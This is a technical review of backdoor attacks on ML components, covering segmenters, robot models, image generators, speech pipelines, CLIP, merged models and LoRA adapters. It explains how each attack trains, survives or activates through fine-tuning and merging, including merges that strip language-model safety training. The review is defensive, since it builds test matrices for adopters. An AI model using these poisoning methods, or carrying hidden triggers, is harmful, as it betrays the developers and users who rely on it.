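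- D_clean = the average of ‖g′(f′(x), h(p)) − g(f′(x), h(p))‖², over clean frames and prompts

E_clean serves the same purpose as the L2 term in BadEncoder. D_attack trains the decoder to return the target mask for a triggered frame wherever the user clicks. D_clean keeps the decoder's other masks close to those of the reference decoder.

Both decoders in D_clean receive embeddings from the altered encoder. The decoder stage can therefore train g′ to match the reference decoder on those embeddings, but this term will not restore any detail required by the reference decoder that was lost in the encoder stage.

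The attack is not demanding to run. It took 167 minutes on the team's hardware, compared with 98 for ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the extra time was spent running the reference model. Changing either λ between 0.5 and 2 hardly affected the results, so an attacker would need little trial and error to balance the terms.

### Which stage installs the backdoor

The team measured clean performance by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one frame, intersection over union is the number of pixels that the predicted and correct masks share, divided by the number in either mask. If the object covers 100 pixels and the model marks 80, of which 60 are correct, the masks share 60 pixels and together cover 120, so the score is 0.5. A perfect mask scores 1, and an empty mask scores 0 if the object is visible. The mIoU is the average of these scores over the frames of a video.

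The team then ran each stage on its own. These are the results on DAVIS with the patch trigger and a click as the prompt.

| Training | Clean performance (mIoU) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder stage only | 0.389 | 94.4% |
| Decoder stage only | 0.512 | 3.9% |
| Both stages | 0.556 | 93.0% |

The encoder stage alone produces a working backdoor, but the model performs its normal task poorly. Adding the decoder stage raises the mIoU by 0.167 and lowers attack success by 1.4 points. The decoder stage alone does little better than ordinary poisoning, even though its loss directly trains the model to output an empty mask on triggered frames. The encoder stage therefore installs the backdoor, and the decoder stage mainly restores performance on clean inputs, though the mIoU stays below the 0.642 of a clean SAM 2.

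This ablation is better evidence about cause than the gradient comparison, because each row reports the result of removing a specific part of training. It shows that changing the encoder is necessary in this set-up, but not that the gradients explain why.

Adding the decoder stage can strengthen the backdoor. With a full outline as the prompt, it raised the attack success rate from 39.5% to 48.3%. But a badly designed decoder loss can undo part of the encoder stage's effect. BadVSFM's loss scores masks both pixel by pixel and by overall overlap. With only one of these scores, success with a box prompt fell to between 61% and 65%, well below the 94.5% that the encoder stage had reached by itself.

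### An empty mask may be an easy target

In the first row of the table, the decoder returned an empty mask for 94.4% of triggered frames, although nobody had trained it to do so. This is probably because a segmenter decides for every pixel whether it belongs to the object. If the embedding no longer resembles anything the decoder has learned to recognise, the decoder may classify every pixel as outside the object. An empty mask is also a normal output for SAM 2, which has to handle objects that leave the scene or pass behind something.

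The encoder stage may therefore need only to disturb the embedding, which is much easier than steering it to a chosen result. This reading fits one of the team's robustness tests, in which heavy JPEG compression raised the attack success rate from 42.7% to 76.1% when the prompt was an outline. Compression would not normally make a trigger clearer, but the damage it does to the image may be enough to empty some masks. The team gives no rate for compressed frames without the trigger, so the effect of compression can't be separated from that of the trigger.

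The researchers also tried a circle in the centre of the frame as the target mask and scored 42.0% with a click. That figure is the average overlap with the circle, whereas the 93.0% for empty masks is a share of frames, so comparing them does not show how much harder the circle is. A stage ablation with the circle would be more informative. An untouched decoder is unlikely to draw a centred circle by accident, so the decoder stage would probably have to contribute much more. The conclusion that the encoder installs the backdoor is well supported for making objects disappear but so far untested for other targets.

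Anyone assessing a claim like this should ask for a control in which the researchers disturb the clean encoder's embeddings at random, by about as much as the trigger does, and count the empty masks. If the count is high, the attack has less control over the output than its success rate suggests. It could still do harm, because a surgical tool or a pedestrian would still be missing from the output.

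### Results on four related segmenters

The team repeated the attack on four other video segmenters. MedSAM2 and BioSAM2 adapt SAM 2 to medical images, SAM2-Long changes how SAM 2 uses memory in long videos, and EdgeTAM is built to run on small devices. The results below are for DAVIS.

| Model | Trigger | Prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeTAM | Patch | Click | 93.2% |
| SAM2-Long | Blended texture | Click | 92.3% |
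| BioSAM2 | Blended texture | Outline | 88.6% |
| MedSAM2 | Patch | Outline | 59.3% |

The BioSAM2 figure stands out because outlines protected the original SAM 2 considerably, with the highest attack success rate on the same videos being 66.1%. An adopter can't assume that detailed prompts will protect a derived model as well as they protected the original.

All four models are close relatives of SAM 2, so the results are weak evidence about segmenters with a different design. The team attacked each model directly, which does not show that a backdoor planted in SAM 2 would pass to models that others build from it. The team tested the medical models on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, so the attack could behave differently on scans or surgical footage.

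Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only a few models, that their two datasets are fairly small with limited variety of scenes, and that clean performance varied with the prompt, trigger and dataset. Their test set is also a limited guide to real use because the trigger appears in every frame. In practice, a trigger such as a sticker or an object might enter the scene halfway through a video. SAM 2's memory would by then hold good masks from earlier frames, which might help it keep track of the object it was segmenting.

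The trigger can look natural. The team used an image generator to add a leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball to each frame, and the attack success rates were 91.3% to 93.7% when the prompt was a click. Because the objects were edited into the frames, this test doesn't show whether filming a real cone would trigger the backdoor. The success rate fell when the trigger was harder to see, for example from 91.8% to 68.1% when three-quarters of the patch was covered.

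### Whether other attacks divide the work the same way

The closest parallel is in robotics. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. *BadVLA* (2025) divides such a model into a perception module, which acts as the encoder, and the components that turn its embeddings into actions. The attack first trains the perception module to minimise

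average of ‖f′(x) − f(x)‖² − α·(average of ‖f′(x ⊕ e) − f′(x)‖²)

The first term keeps clean embeddings where they were, the second pushes triggered embeddings away from clean ones, and α weights the second term. The average cosine similarity between clean and triggered embeddings fell from 0.98 to 0.21. The attacker then freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the model on clean data alone.

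The BadVLA team tested this on OpenVLA, a public robot model, with four groups of simulated tasks.

| Training | Clean tasks completed | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.7% | – |
| Perception stage only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both stages, without the term that separates triggered embeddings | 92.1% | 1.2% |
| Both stages, without the term that preserves clean embeddings | 74.2% | 76.5% |
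| Both stages, complete | 95.9% | 98.8% |

The second row seems to contradict the BadVSFM result, since here the encoder stage alone has an attack success rate of zero. The explanation is in how the team calculates the rate:

(1 − triggered success ÷ reference's triggered success) × (clean success ÷ reference's clean success)

Here "success" means completing the robot's task. A model that fails every clean task scores zero because of the second factor, whatever the trigger does. The row therefore shows that the robot couldn't complete its tasks after the perception stage, but not whether the trigger already worked. The third row is better evidence, because the robot still works there and the trigger has almost no effect. With that correction, the stages have the same roles as in BadVSFM. The perception stage installs the trigger, and the later stage restores normal behaviour.

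The same formula complicates the comparison with ordinary poisoning. Both simpler attacks the team tried scored 0% because the robot failed all its tasks, with or without the trigger. In SAM 2, by contrast, the poisoned model kept working and ignored the trigger. The robot may have failed its clean tasks because the simpler attacks were badly tuned, so these results are weak evidence that robot models need a staged attack.

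BadVLA's attacker cannot choose what the robot does. The trigger produces embeddings that the later components were never trained on, and the robot's actions become erratic. The arm starts out normally, then small errors build up until it misses the object. BadVLA explicitly relies on this mechanism, which is also the suspected cause of the empty masks. The paper leaves targeted attacks, which would make the robot perform a chosen action, for future work.

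The second stage of BadVLA should worry adopters more than that of BadVSFM because it needs no triggered data. An adopter who downloads a backdoored perception module, freezes it and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations would carry out that stage for the attacker.

A backdoor in a text-to-image system can work without a second training stage. In these systems, a text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, and a diffusion model turns random noise into a picture that fits them. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) changes only the text encoder. When the prompt contains a trigger character, the altered encoder produces the embedding that the clean encoder would produce for a different prompt, chosen by the attacker. A second loss term keeps the embeddings of ordinary prompts close to those of the clean encoder. The diffusion model needs no changes because it can already draw the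 attacker's prompt. For the same reason, BadEncoder does not need to change the adopter's head.

An attack on the text encoder alone can produce only what the diffusion model can already draw from a prompt. To produce one specific picture, Jiang, He and colleagues (2024) altered both components in *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*. Their text encoder responds to the trigger with a special embedding, and their diffusion model responds to that embedding with the attacker's picture. Each component has its own loss, again with one term for the attack and one that ties clean behaviour to a normal model. But here each component holds half of the backdoor rather than repairing the other, and the attacker can train the halves separately.

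Jiang's team checked this by mixing clean and altered components. With a clean text encoder and the altered diffusion model, pictures made from triggered prompts had an average SSIM similarity of 0.11 to the attacker's picture. With both components altered, the average was about 0.95, and it stayed between 0.93 and 0.96 across nine combinations of three text encoders and three diffusion models. For an altered text encoder with a clean diffusion model, the main results include image-quality scores and example pictures but no attack score, so the claim that the altered encoder is harmless by itself is less well supported.

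| Attack | Change to the encoder | Change to the later component | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVSFM | Separates triggered frames from clean ones | Learns the target mask and repairs clean masks | The mask, most reliably when it is empty |
| BadVLA | Separates triggered images from clean ones | Restores clean performance, using clean data only | Whether the robot fails |
| Rickrolling | Gives triggered prompts the embedding of another prompt | None | Anything the diffusion model can draw from a prompt |
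| Jiang and colleagues | Gives triggered prompts a special embedding | Turns that embedding into the attacker's picture or style | A specific picture, or a style |

BadVSFM's division of labour between encoder and decoder is therefore common to attacks that map triggered inputs to representations unfamiliar to the decoder, but not to all attacks. The attacker can leave the decoder unchanged if the encoder maps those inputs to representations the decoder can already process, but must train the decoder if the attack needs an output it could not otherwise produce.

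### Comparisons when both components come from one supplier

A supplier who provides both components can adjust each to hide problems in the other, so good results from the pair are only weak evidence that either one is clean. If the adopter has a clean model of the same design, the most useful comparison is to swap in its encoder and decoder one at a time. For a model derived from SAM 2, the clean model would be Meta's original release in the same version and encoder size.

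The table lists the results to expect from a segmenter backdoored with BadVSFM. The second row is based on the stage ablation, where running only the encoder stage is equivalent to pairing an altered encoder with an unaltered decoder.

| Encoder | Decoder | Clean frames | Triggered frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's | Supplier's | Good masks | Empty masks |
| Supplier's | Clean | Noticeably worse masks | Empty masks |
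| Clean | Supplier's | Probably normal masks | Probably normal masks |
| Clean | Clean | Normal masks | Normal masks |

The third row is a prediction, because BadVSFM does not report this pairing. The closest experiment used the decoder stage alone and had a 3.9% attack success rate.

The adopter can test all four combinations of the supplier's and clean encoders and decoders on clean frames without knowing the trigger. If the supplier's encoder does well with its own decoder but badly with a clean one, the cause may be a backdoor, but it is often ordinary fine-tuning, which also adjusts the two components to each other. The adopter should therefore run the same swap on a trusted model fine-tuned in a similar way, and check whether the supplier's model shows a clearly larger drop.

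Swapping components is much more informative when the adopter has a suspected trigger to test. If the trigger makes masks vanish with the supplier's encoder, whichever decoder is attached, and they return with a clean encoder, the fault is in the encoder. The adopter can also compare the two encoders' embeddings of a frame before and after adding the suspected trigger. A small patch should change a clean encoder's embedding very little. In the robot model, for example, the similarity was 0.98.

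If the trigger is a natural object, the adopter can look for candidates in ordinary footage. The adopter runs the supplier's model and the reference model on the same videos and collects the frames where only the supplier's model returns an empty mask. A few such frames are normal. If many of the collected frames contain a traffic cone, the adopter can add cones to other frames and check whether the supplier's model returns empty masks for those as well. This method will not find an artificial pattern that never occurs in the adopter's videos.

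When no clean model is available, the adopter can still compare the masks returned by different prompts. BadVSFM succeeded about half as often on SAM 2 with an outline as with a click, so frames where a click returns no mask and an outline returns a good one are worth examining. Clean models also do better with outlines, so only a missing mask, not a poorer one, counts as a warning sign. This check can miss a backdoor, because the BioSAM2 result shows that the attack can sometimes succeed with both prompts.

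Exchanging components would miss a backdoor like that of Jiang and colleagues, in which each altered component is designed to behave normally beside a clean partner. Both mixed pairings would pass, and only the supplier's complete pair would misbehave, so the adopter also has to test the exact combination that will be deployed. Systems with more than two components require tests of more pairings. Many newer image generators use several text encoders, and *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) investigates the smallest set of them that an attacker must alter. An adopter who replaces only one encoder may leave the altered one in place.

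## Testing whether a backdoor survives retraining, fine-tuning and merging

Swapping components in a finished system can show which one causes a fault, but most adopters change a component after downloading it or train other parts around it. Either step can remove a backdoor, leave it in place, or activate one that previously had no effect. Propagation means that a backdoor in one component survives when other components are trained on clean data.

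### Three designs for isolating a component

Fortier and colleagues studied how a backdoor propagates through the three trained parts of their speech model: the audio encoder, the connector and the LoRA adapters. They first poisoned all three together, with the typewriter click as the trigger. The target output was "This is a malicious sentence." for transcription and "angry" for emotion. They then used three designs that differ in which parts the poisoned data can change.

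| Design | The part under study | The other two parts | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze one clean part | Frozen, from a clean pipeline | Trained on poisoned data | Whether the backdoor can form without this part |
| Poison one part only | Trained on poisoned data | Frozen, from a clean pipeline | Whether this part can carry the backdoor by itself |
| Reuse one poisoned part | Frozen, from the fully poisoned pipeline | Trained on clean data | Whether the backdoor propagates into a new system |

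The clean parts came from a pipeline trained on the same kind of data under the same conditions, so the poison was the only intended difference. The third design is closest to what an adopter does with a downloaded encoder, while the second is closer to putting a poisoned part into a finished system.

These are the main attack success rates:

| Poisoned part | Rest of the pipeline | Transcription | Emotion |
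|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | – | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Encoder only | Clean and frozen | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Adapters only | Clean and frozen | 0% | 57.1% |
| Encoder, reused | Retrained on clean data | 0% | 63.5% |

The encoder can carry either backdoor almost by itself. The connector mattered less than the encoder but more than the adapters. Fortier's team suggests that this is because the encoder determines which information about the sound reaches the rest of the system, the connector can add a little while converting that information, and the language model mostly turns what it receives into text.

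A trustworthy encoder is still not enough to protect the system, since poisoned adapters alone can carry the emotion backdoor.

Backdoors usually did not carry over when a poisoned part was reused. Reusing the connector or the set of adapters carried over neither backdoor, and reusing the encoder carried over only the one for emotion. The team also reused encoders with backdoors for the speaker's gender and age. Both attacks failed, although their success rates had been above 94% when the whole pipeline was poisoned.

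The reused encoder's success on emotion fell from 99.3% to 63.5% after clean retraining. That encoder came from the fully poisoned pipeline, where all the parts had adapted to each other. The 90.1% in the table belongs to a different encoder, which learned the backdoor alongside a clean, frozen connector and language model, so it shouldn't be used as the baseline for the 63.5%.

To make clean components output the attacker's sentence, an encoder has to produce embeddings that those components already interpret as that sentence. A backdoor in such an encoder might propagate better than one that depends on other poisoned components. The reuse experiments did not test this kind of encoder, so the last row of the table may understate the risk from an encoder that someone poisoned for release.

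### Where the backdoor disappears

To find where the attack stopped working, Fortier's team took 100 test recordings for each task and added the trigger click to a copy of each. They compared the embeddings of each pair after the encoder and after the connector. In a clean pipeline, the click hardly changed the embedding at either point.

In the poisoned encoders, the cosine similarity within pairs fell to 0.62 for transcription and to between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other tasks. After passing through a connector trained on clean data, the pairs for transcription, gender and age were almost perfectly aligned again. The emotion pairs recovered only to 0.93, so part of the trigger's effect reached the language model. The size of the change in the encoder was a poor predictor of whether a backdoor survived, since the transcription backdoor caused the largest change and disappeared completely.

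These measurements also show that the frozen encoder still gave triggered recordings unusual embeddings after clean retraining, but the new connector had learned to discard the difference. Someone who tested only the finished system would find no transcription backdoor and might pass the encoder on as safe. Another adopter could then train a connector that preserves the difference.

Fortier's team suggests that a backdoor survives when its false label is plausible. A recording of someone reading from a novel clearly does not contain the words "This is a malicious sentence", so clean training teaches the connector to output the right words again. Emotion is more ambiguous. The clean pipeline identified it correctly in only 61.2% of recordings, and a clip labelled "fear" might pass for anger, so clean training does less to correct the false association.

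The hypothesis fits the contrast between transcription and emotion, but the age result is harder to explain. The clean model's age estimates were wrong by 5.2 years on average, so the target age of 25 would be a plausible answer for many speakers in their twenties, yet that backdoor failed. An easy check would be to sort the age results by the speaker's true age and see whether the attack did better near 25. A stronger test would keep the emotion data and change only the target, comparing an emotion that listeners often confuse with the true one and an emotion they rarely confuse with it.

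Some of the 63.5% could also be ordinary error. If the clean pipeline's mistakes were spread evenly over the five wrong emotions, it would label about 8% of the other recordings angry. By this rough estimate, the backdoor would still account for most of the effect.

All the component experiments used one small pipeline, with a language model of 1.1 billion parameters, and one trigger sound, a click. For transcription, the click had to recur throughout the recording, because a single click did not work. The tasks also used different datasets and shares of poisoned recordings, so label ambiguity was not the only difference between them. The attack was plain data poisoning, which, unlike TransTroj, is not designed to survive retraining.

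### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

An attacker can also make the adopter's fine-tuning part of the attack. Li, Wang and colleagues presented such a method, *Dormant Backdoor*, at the AAAI conference in 2026. The attacker publishes a model on which the trigger has no visible effect until the adopter fine-tunes the model on clean data.

The attacker prepares for this by simulating the fine-tuning. Let θ be the weights to be published and θc those of a clean model. Starting from θ, the attacker takes a few ordinary training steps on public data and calls the result θ′, a forecast of the adopter's fine-tuned model. The attacker then adjusts θ and a faint trigger pattern together to minimise

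L = L_attack + λ1·L_clean + λ2·L_hidden

where

- L_attack = the error between the output of θ′ on triggered pictures and the target
- L_clean = the error of θ′ on clean pictures, measured against their correct labels
- L_hidden = the difference between the output probabilities of θ and θc on clean pictures

The first two terms concern the forecast model and the third concerns the published one. The paper's central assumption is that fine-tuning on different datasets moves the weights in broadly similar directions. If this holds, the attacker doesn't need the adopter's data.

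The team tested this on CLIP, an image and text model, with ImageNet as the attacker's public data. The adopter fine-tuned CLIP with LoRA on one of five other image datasets, using 16 pictures per class. The team put three existing attacks through the same process: BadNets and Blended, which use a fixed trigger, and BadCLIP, which was designed for CLIP.

| Attack | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
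|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.2–99.8% | 4.5–63.6% |
| Blended | 98.8–100.0% | 28.7–86.2% |
| BadCLIP | 98.5–100.0% | 74.2–98.1% |
| Dormant Backdoor | 0.1–0.6% | 99.2–99.7% |

Each range covers the five datasets. With Dormant Backdoor, accuracy on clean pictures stayed within about two points of a clean model's, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the backdoor at either stage.

On one dataset, Li and colleagues also varied the adopter's choices one at a time, including model size, optimiser and learning rate. The attack's lowest success rate was 94.1%, when the adopter trained only prompt embeddings, compared with 96.5% when the adopter updated every weight. Changing the fine-tuning method therefore does not protect against this attack, at least for models like CLIP.

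The ablation suggests that the simulation matters. Before fine-tuning, the trigger already worked 85.0% of the time without the simulation and 99.2% of the time without L_hidden. But the published loss does not directly penalise a trigger that works before fine-tuning, because L_hidden compares the two models only on clean pictures. It is unclear why matching a clean model on those pictures should keep the trigger inactive.

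Two other gaps limit how far an adopter can trust the headline result. The results include the accuracy of clean models that went through the same fine-tuning, but not how often the trigger made them predict the target class. Because the attacker optimises the trigger as well as the weights, some of the attack's success might not depend on the backdoor. The same doubt applies to TransTroj. The target was also the first class in each dataset, which an attacker who knew nothing about the adopter's task could not choose. That attacker would have to pick a common class, such as "dog", and hope the task includes it.

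Before *Dormant Backdoor*, Latent Backdoor (2019) planted an incomplete backdoor that the adopter's training completed, and Hibernated Backdoor (2022) altered the model so that training on clean examples pushed it towards the attacker's behaviour. Both attacks needed access to the adopter's data or a close substitute.

*Watch your steps* (2025) applies the simulation idea to language models. The target behaviours are inserting advertisements, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Once the user has fine-tuned the model, these behaviours don't depend on a trigger in the input, so they are not strictly backdoors. They are also easier to test for, because an adopter can compare refusals and unwanted advertising before and after fine-tuning without having to guess a trigger.

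### BadBone and the news report about it

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes *BadBone*, an attack by Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) that is separate from *Dormant Backdoor*. "Customize" has a narrower meaning there.

The adopter in *BadBone* uses visual prompt learning, which changes none of the model's weights. They train a border of pixels to put around every picture and reuse some of the model's existing labels for the new task, so "goldfish" might stand for "automobile". The backdoor activates only when a picture has both the learned border and the trigger.

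The attacker cannot see the adopter's border, so the attack alternates between two steps. In one, the attacker learns a border on similar pictures, as the adopter would. In the other, the attacker keeps that border fixed and trains the model to give the target when the trigger is also present, while preserving accuracy on clean pictures from the new task and the model's original training. With ResNet50, a standard network, attack success rates on three tasks were between 96.9% and 99.2%, compared with 10.7% to 23.0% for clean models with a learned border.

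The attack still worked when the attacker's rehearsal differed in some ways from the adopter's work. On a smaller network, it succeeded 97.3% of the time with a patch of learned pixels in place of the border. Rehearsing on a different collection of everyday photographs gave a success rate of 97.6%. Rehearsing on faces labelled by gender still gave 79.3%, but the finished model was too inaccurate to deploy, classifying only 11.5% of clean pictures correctly, close to guessing among ten classes.

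Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker needs a fair idea of the adopter's task, and that the attack may work less well if the adopter doesn't follow the provider's assignment of labels. Choosing the assignment independently is therefore an easy precaution, though the team did not measure how much it helps. Help Net Security notes that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

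The experiment behind the claim that the trigger does nothing by itself needs to be repeated. On ImageNet pictures with the trigger but no border, the backdoored and clean models both predicted the target class 0.10% of the time. The backdoored and clean versions of ResNet50 also had the same error rate on those pictures, 24.16%. Yet on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the backdoored ResNet50 had an error rate of about 28%, compared with about 24% for the clean one. If these figures are right, adding the trigger made the backdoored model more accurate. A mistake in the measurement or the table is more likely.

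The attack in *BadBone* also raises the model's accuracy noticeably. On CIFAR10, with a learned border around the images, a clean ResNet50 reached 51.6% accuracy and the backdoored one reached 91.0%, because the attacker had trained it on pictures from the same task. Anyone who finds a gain that large when comparing a downloaded model with the original should ask the publisher what else the model was trained on.

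### Merging two models that each pass

Merging combines the weights of several models into one, with little or no further training. The models need the same design and normally start from the same base. The simplest method is to average each weight across the models.

Merging with clean models tends to weaken an ordinary backdoor. In *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), researchers merged a backdoored BERT model for judging film reviews with clean models trained on other review collections. The attack success rate fell further as they added more clean models. They also merged the backdoored model with each of the 28 possible pairs from eight Hugging Face models of unknown quality, and attack success again fell markedly.

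In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced the opposite result with an attack called MergeBackdoor. The attacker releases two models in which the trigger has no effect until someone merges them.

Simple arithmetic shows how harmless parts can combine this way. Suppose the trigger's effect on the output is the product of two weights, a and b. One model has a = 2 and b = 0, and the other has a = 0 and b = 2. The product is zero in both, so the trigger does nothing. Averaging the models gives a = 1 and b = 1, so the product is 1 and the trigger now affects the output. Signals in a real network pass through many layers of weights, so the combinations can be far more complicated.

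MergeBackdoor finds such combinations by training the models together. For two models with weights θ1 and θ2, the objective amounts to minimising

J = C(θ1) + C(θ2) + B(merge(θ1, θ2))

where

- C = one model's error when both clean and triggered inputs should receive their correct labels
- B = the merged model's error when clean inputs should receive their correct labels and triggered inputs the target

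After each batch of training data, the attacker adds up the gradients from all the terms, updates the separate models and merges them again. This trains the separate models to resist the trigger but the merged model to respond to it.

Wang and colleagues tested image classifiers, BERT and two 7-billion-parameter language models on 12 datasets. Attack success rose from the level of random guessing before merging to nearly 100% afterwards. Random guessing succeeds about 10% of the time with ten kinds of object but about 50% of the time with positive and negative reviews, so readers need the actual rate for each dataset.

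The team used four merging methods, including ones that discard some of each model's changes before combining them. The backdoor kept a high success rate across settings where the merged model still performed its normal tasks well. It also survived when the team added clean models to the merge. An adopter therefore can't rely on adjusting the merge or adding clean models to remove this backdoor.

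The attacker still has to persuade someone to merge the matching pair of models, perhaps by publishing them as complementary tools. An adopter who uses only one of them gets no backdoor, and the objective does not train either model to produce a backdoor when merged with an unrelated one. Detectors did not reliably flag the separate models, and Wang and colleagues recommend checking the merged model.

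Other attacks need only one malicious contributor. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) designed *BadMerging* so that a backdoor in that contributor's model survives the merge. *LoBAM* (2024) reports that such attacks are much less effective when the attacker trains the malicious model with LoRA instead of updating all its weights, and presents a method that restores a high success rate. The drop in effectiveness reflected a weakness in the earlier attacks, so it isn't evidence that merging adapters is safe.

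Merging can also remove a language model's safety training without any trigger. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, hide changes in several models that each behave safely on their own but become severely misaligned when merged. An adopter could test for this by sending the merged model ordinary harmful requests.

### Adapters that are harmless until combined

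Adapters should be tested separately because people combine them freely. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, and that many users do at most a quick check before merging one into a model. It also shows experimentally that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor in an adapter, despite its small number of weights. But in the speech pipeline, poisoned adapters had no effect on transcription. Those adapters received their input from a clean encoder that passed on little trace of the click, whereas an adapter on a text model receives the trigger words directly.

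MergeBackdoor is already practical with adapters, since Wang's team released its language-model examples as pairs of adapters. *LoRango* (2026) describes a similar attack on image generators. Each of two adapters provides its advertised style or subject when loaded alone, but loading both redirects the output to the attacker's picture. The attack succeeded 98.7% of the time on one image generator and 97.9% on another, compared with 2.8% to 4.6% when the adapters were loaded separately. The prompt contains no trigger because each adapter acts as the trigger for the other, so testing unusual prompts on one adapter would not expose the attack.

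Stacking unrelated adapters with a backdoored one can weaken the backdoor without removing it. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) tested backdoored adapters for the public image generator Stable Diffusion in stacks of up to four. The success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6% for a backdoor that inserts an object, and from 81.4% to 65.5% for one that changes the style. The adapters' legitimate functions also worsened, so the fall may reflect general interference between adapters more than any protective effect.

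The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tests an attack called LoRATK, and the results show why testers need to measure a model's behaviour before merging. The researchers merged a harmless task adapter with a malicious one that changed different layers, then sent the model 99 harmful requests. A Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 98–99% to 9–10%, which is evidence that merging caused the harm. The Llama result provides no such evidence, because that model had refused only 0–2% of the requests before the merge. The survey defines attack success as 100% minus the refusal rate after the merge, so an attack that did nothing to the Llama model would still have scored at least 98%.

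### Why clean training erased some backdoors and activated others

Clean training removed the transcription, gender and age backdoors from the speech pipeline, but it activated Dormant Backdoor in CLIP. The speech and CLIP experiments differ in too many ways for comparing them alone to explain the opposite results, so two narrower comparisons are more useful.

The CLIP experiments compared attacks under the same fine-tuning procedure. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, fine-tuning reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to 4.5% and raised that of Dormant Backdoor to 99.2%. Whether the attacker prepared for fine-tuning clearly matters. But clean fine-tuning is an unreliable way to erase even a simple backdoor. The BadNets attacker had made no such preparation, and the backdoor still worked 63.6% of the time on SUN397, a collection of photographs of places.

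The other comparison kept the attacked model and changed the data. *All-in-One* (2026) describes an attack on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that was not designed to respond to fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned all its weights on either CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions with answers, or WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. These were the attack success rates for the version with a backdoor:

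| Fine-tuning steps | CodeAlpaca | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 93% |
| 150 | 9% | 93% |
| 200 | 14% | 94% |
| 400 | 0% | 95% |

A second version, which inserts the attacker's content into replies, stayed at 0% with CodeAlpaca and between 69% and 73% with WikiText over the same steps. Both datasets were clean, and the effect of WikiText persisted after 1,500 steps. The researchers don't know which property of the data caused the difference.

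This experiment shows that fine-tuning can help an attacker who did not plan for it. It also shows that a backdoor which disappears after fine-tuning on one dataset may survive fine-tuning on another. The backdoor was gone after this model was fine-tuned on code, but fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles activated it. Even in the CodeAlpaca run, the rate at which the model responded to the trigger rose before it fell, so a team that stopped at step 200 would have deployed a model that responded one time in seven.

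An adopter should treat the fine-tuning data, method and stopping point as part of the test, because the result no longer applies if any of them changes.

### A test matrix for the planned system

The adopter needs three versions of the system: the component as delivered, the component after the planned fine-tuning, and the complete merge with every adapter loaded. The adopter also needs a matching version of each, made from a reference model using the same data, settings and order of steps. Without that comparison, the adopter can't distinguish the effects of a backdoor from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning and merging.

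The delivered component has to run inside a system that produces an output. For an encoder, that means adding a clean head or clean, frozen partners, as in Fortier's second design. The fine-tuned version should go through the tests at several checkpoints, including the one chosen for deployment. If the adopter expects to fine-tune repeatedly, each round needs its own test. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) fine-tunes in sequence, first on a clean copy of the poisoned dataset and then on programming and mathematics.

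Every version should receive the same inputs: ordinary task data, the same data with any suspected triggers, and, for a language model, requests it should refuse and harmless requests it should answer. In the table, "fails" means the supplier's version gives the suspicious output clearly more often than the matching reference version does.

| Version tested | If it fails | If it passes |
|---|---|---|
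| Component as delivered | The component probably has an active backdoor. Later training may suppress it without removing it. | The tested triggers do not work yet. Fine-tuning or merging could still activate a backdoor. |
| After the planned fine-tuning | If the delivered component passed, fine-tuning probably activated the backdoor. If it failed, the backdoor survived. | If the delivered component failed, this fine-tuning suppressed the backdoor. Different data or a different stopping point might not. |
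| After the planned merge | If the separate parts passed, their combination is probably responsible. If one of them failed, its backdoor survived the merge. | The result covers this set of parts and these merge settings. Adding or replacing an adapter calls for a new test. |

If the supplier's version and the reference version produce the suspicious output at similar rates, the trigger may also cause that output in clean models, or the cause may be something both versions share, such as the adopter's training data or another adapter. Passing the test also doesn't rule out backdoors with triggers that nobody tried.

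When a merge fails although its parts passed, the adopter can retest it with each part removed in turn. Suppose a system uses adapters A, B and C. If the fault disappears without A or without B but remains without C, then A and B together cause it, as in *LoRango*. Loading only A and B should reproduce the fault. With three adapters, this takes five tests: the full merge, three with one adapter missing, and one to confirm the pair. But if two different pairs can each cause the fault, removing a single adapter may leave one pair active, so an adopter who still sees the fault after every removal should test the pairs directly.

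## Checking the code that comes with a model

The tests so far compare a supplier's weights with those of a reference model. If the adopter runs both sets of weights through the supplier's code, a backdoor in that code will affect both, and the comparison will show no difference.

An architectural backdoor sits in the model definition (the code that sets out the model's operations and their order) or in an exported graph (a file that records those operations for use in other software). It checks for the trigger and changes the computation when the trigger is present. The model doesn't have to learn either step, so its learned weights can be exactly those of a clean model.

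### Backdoors that survive retraining from scratch

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) described the first backdoor of this kind. The backdoor is a connection from the input picture to a later layer of an image classifier, bypassing the layers that learn to recognise features. Fixed arithmetic on that connection produces a large number if the picture contains a small checkerboard and a number close to zero otherwise. The large number outweighs the features the classifier extracted. The connection has to start at the picture because the attacker cannot predict what values the layers will produce after the user trains the model.

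In the hardest test, the user threw away the attacker's weights and retrained the network from scratch on photographs of 12 celebrities. Retraining erased the two weight-based backdoors used for comparison, but the architectural one still worked. When the checkerboard was present, the new classifier labelled every face as Will Smith, although this design doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong label appears. The backdoor also slightly lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images, from 81.4% to 80.2%.

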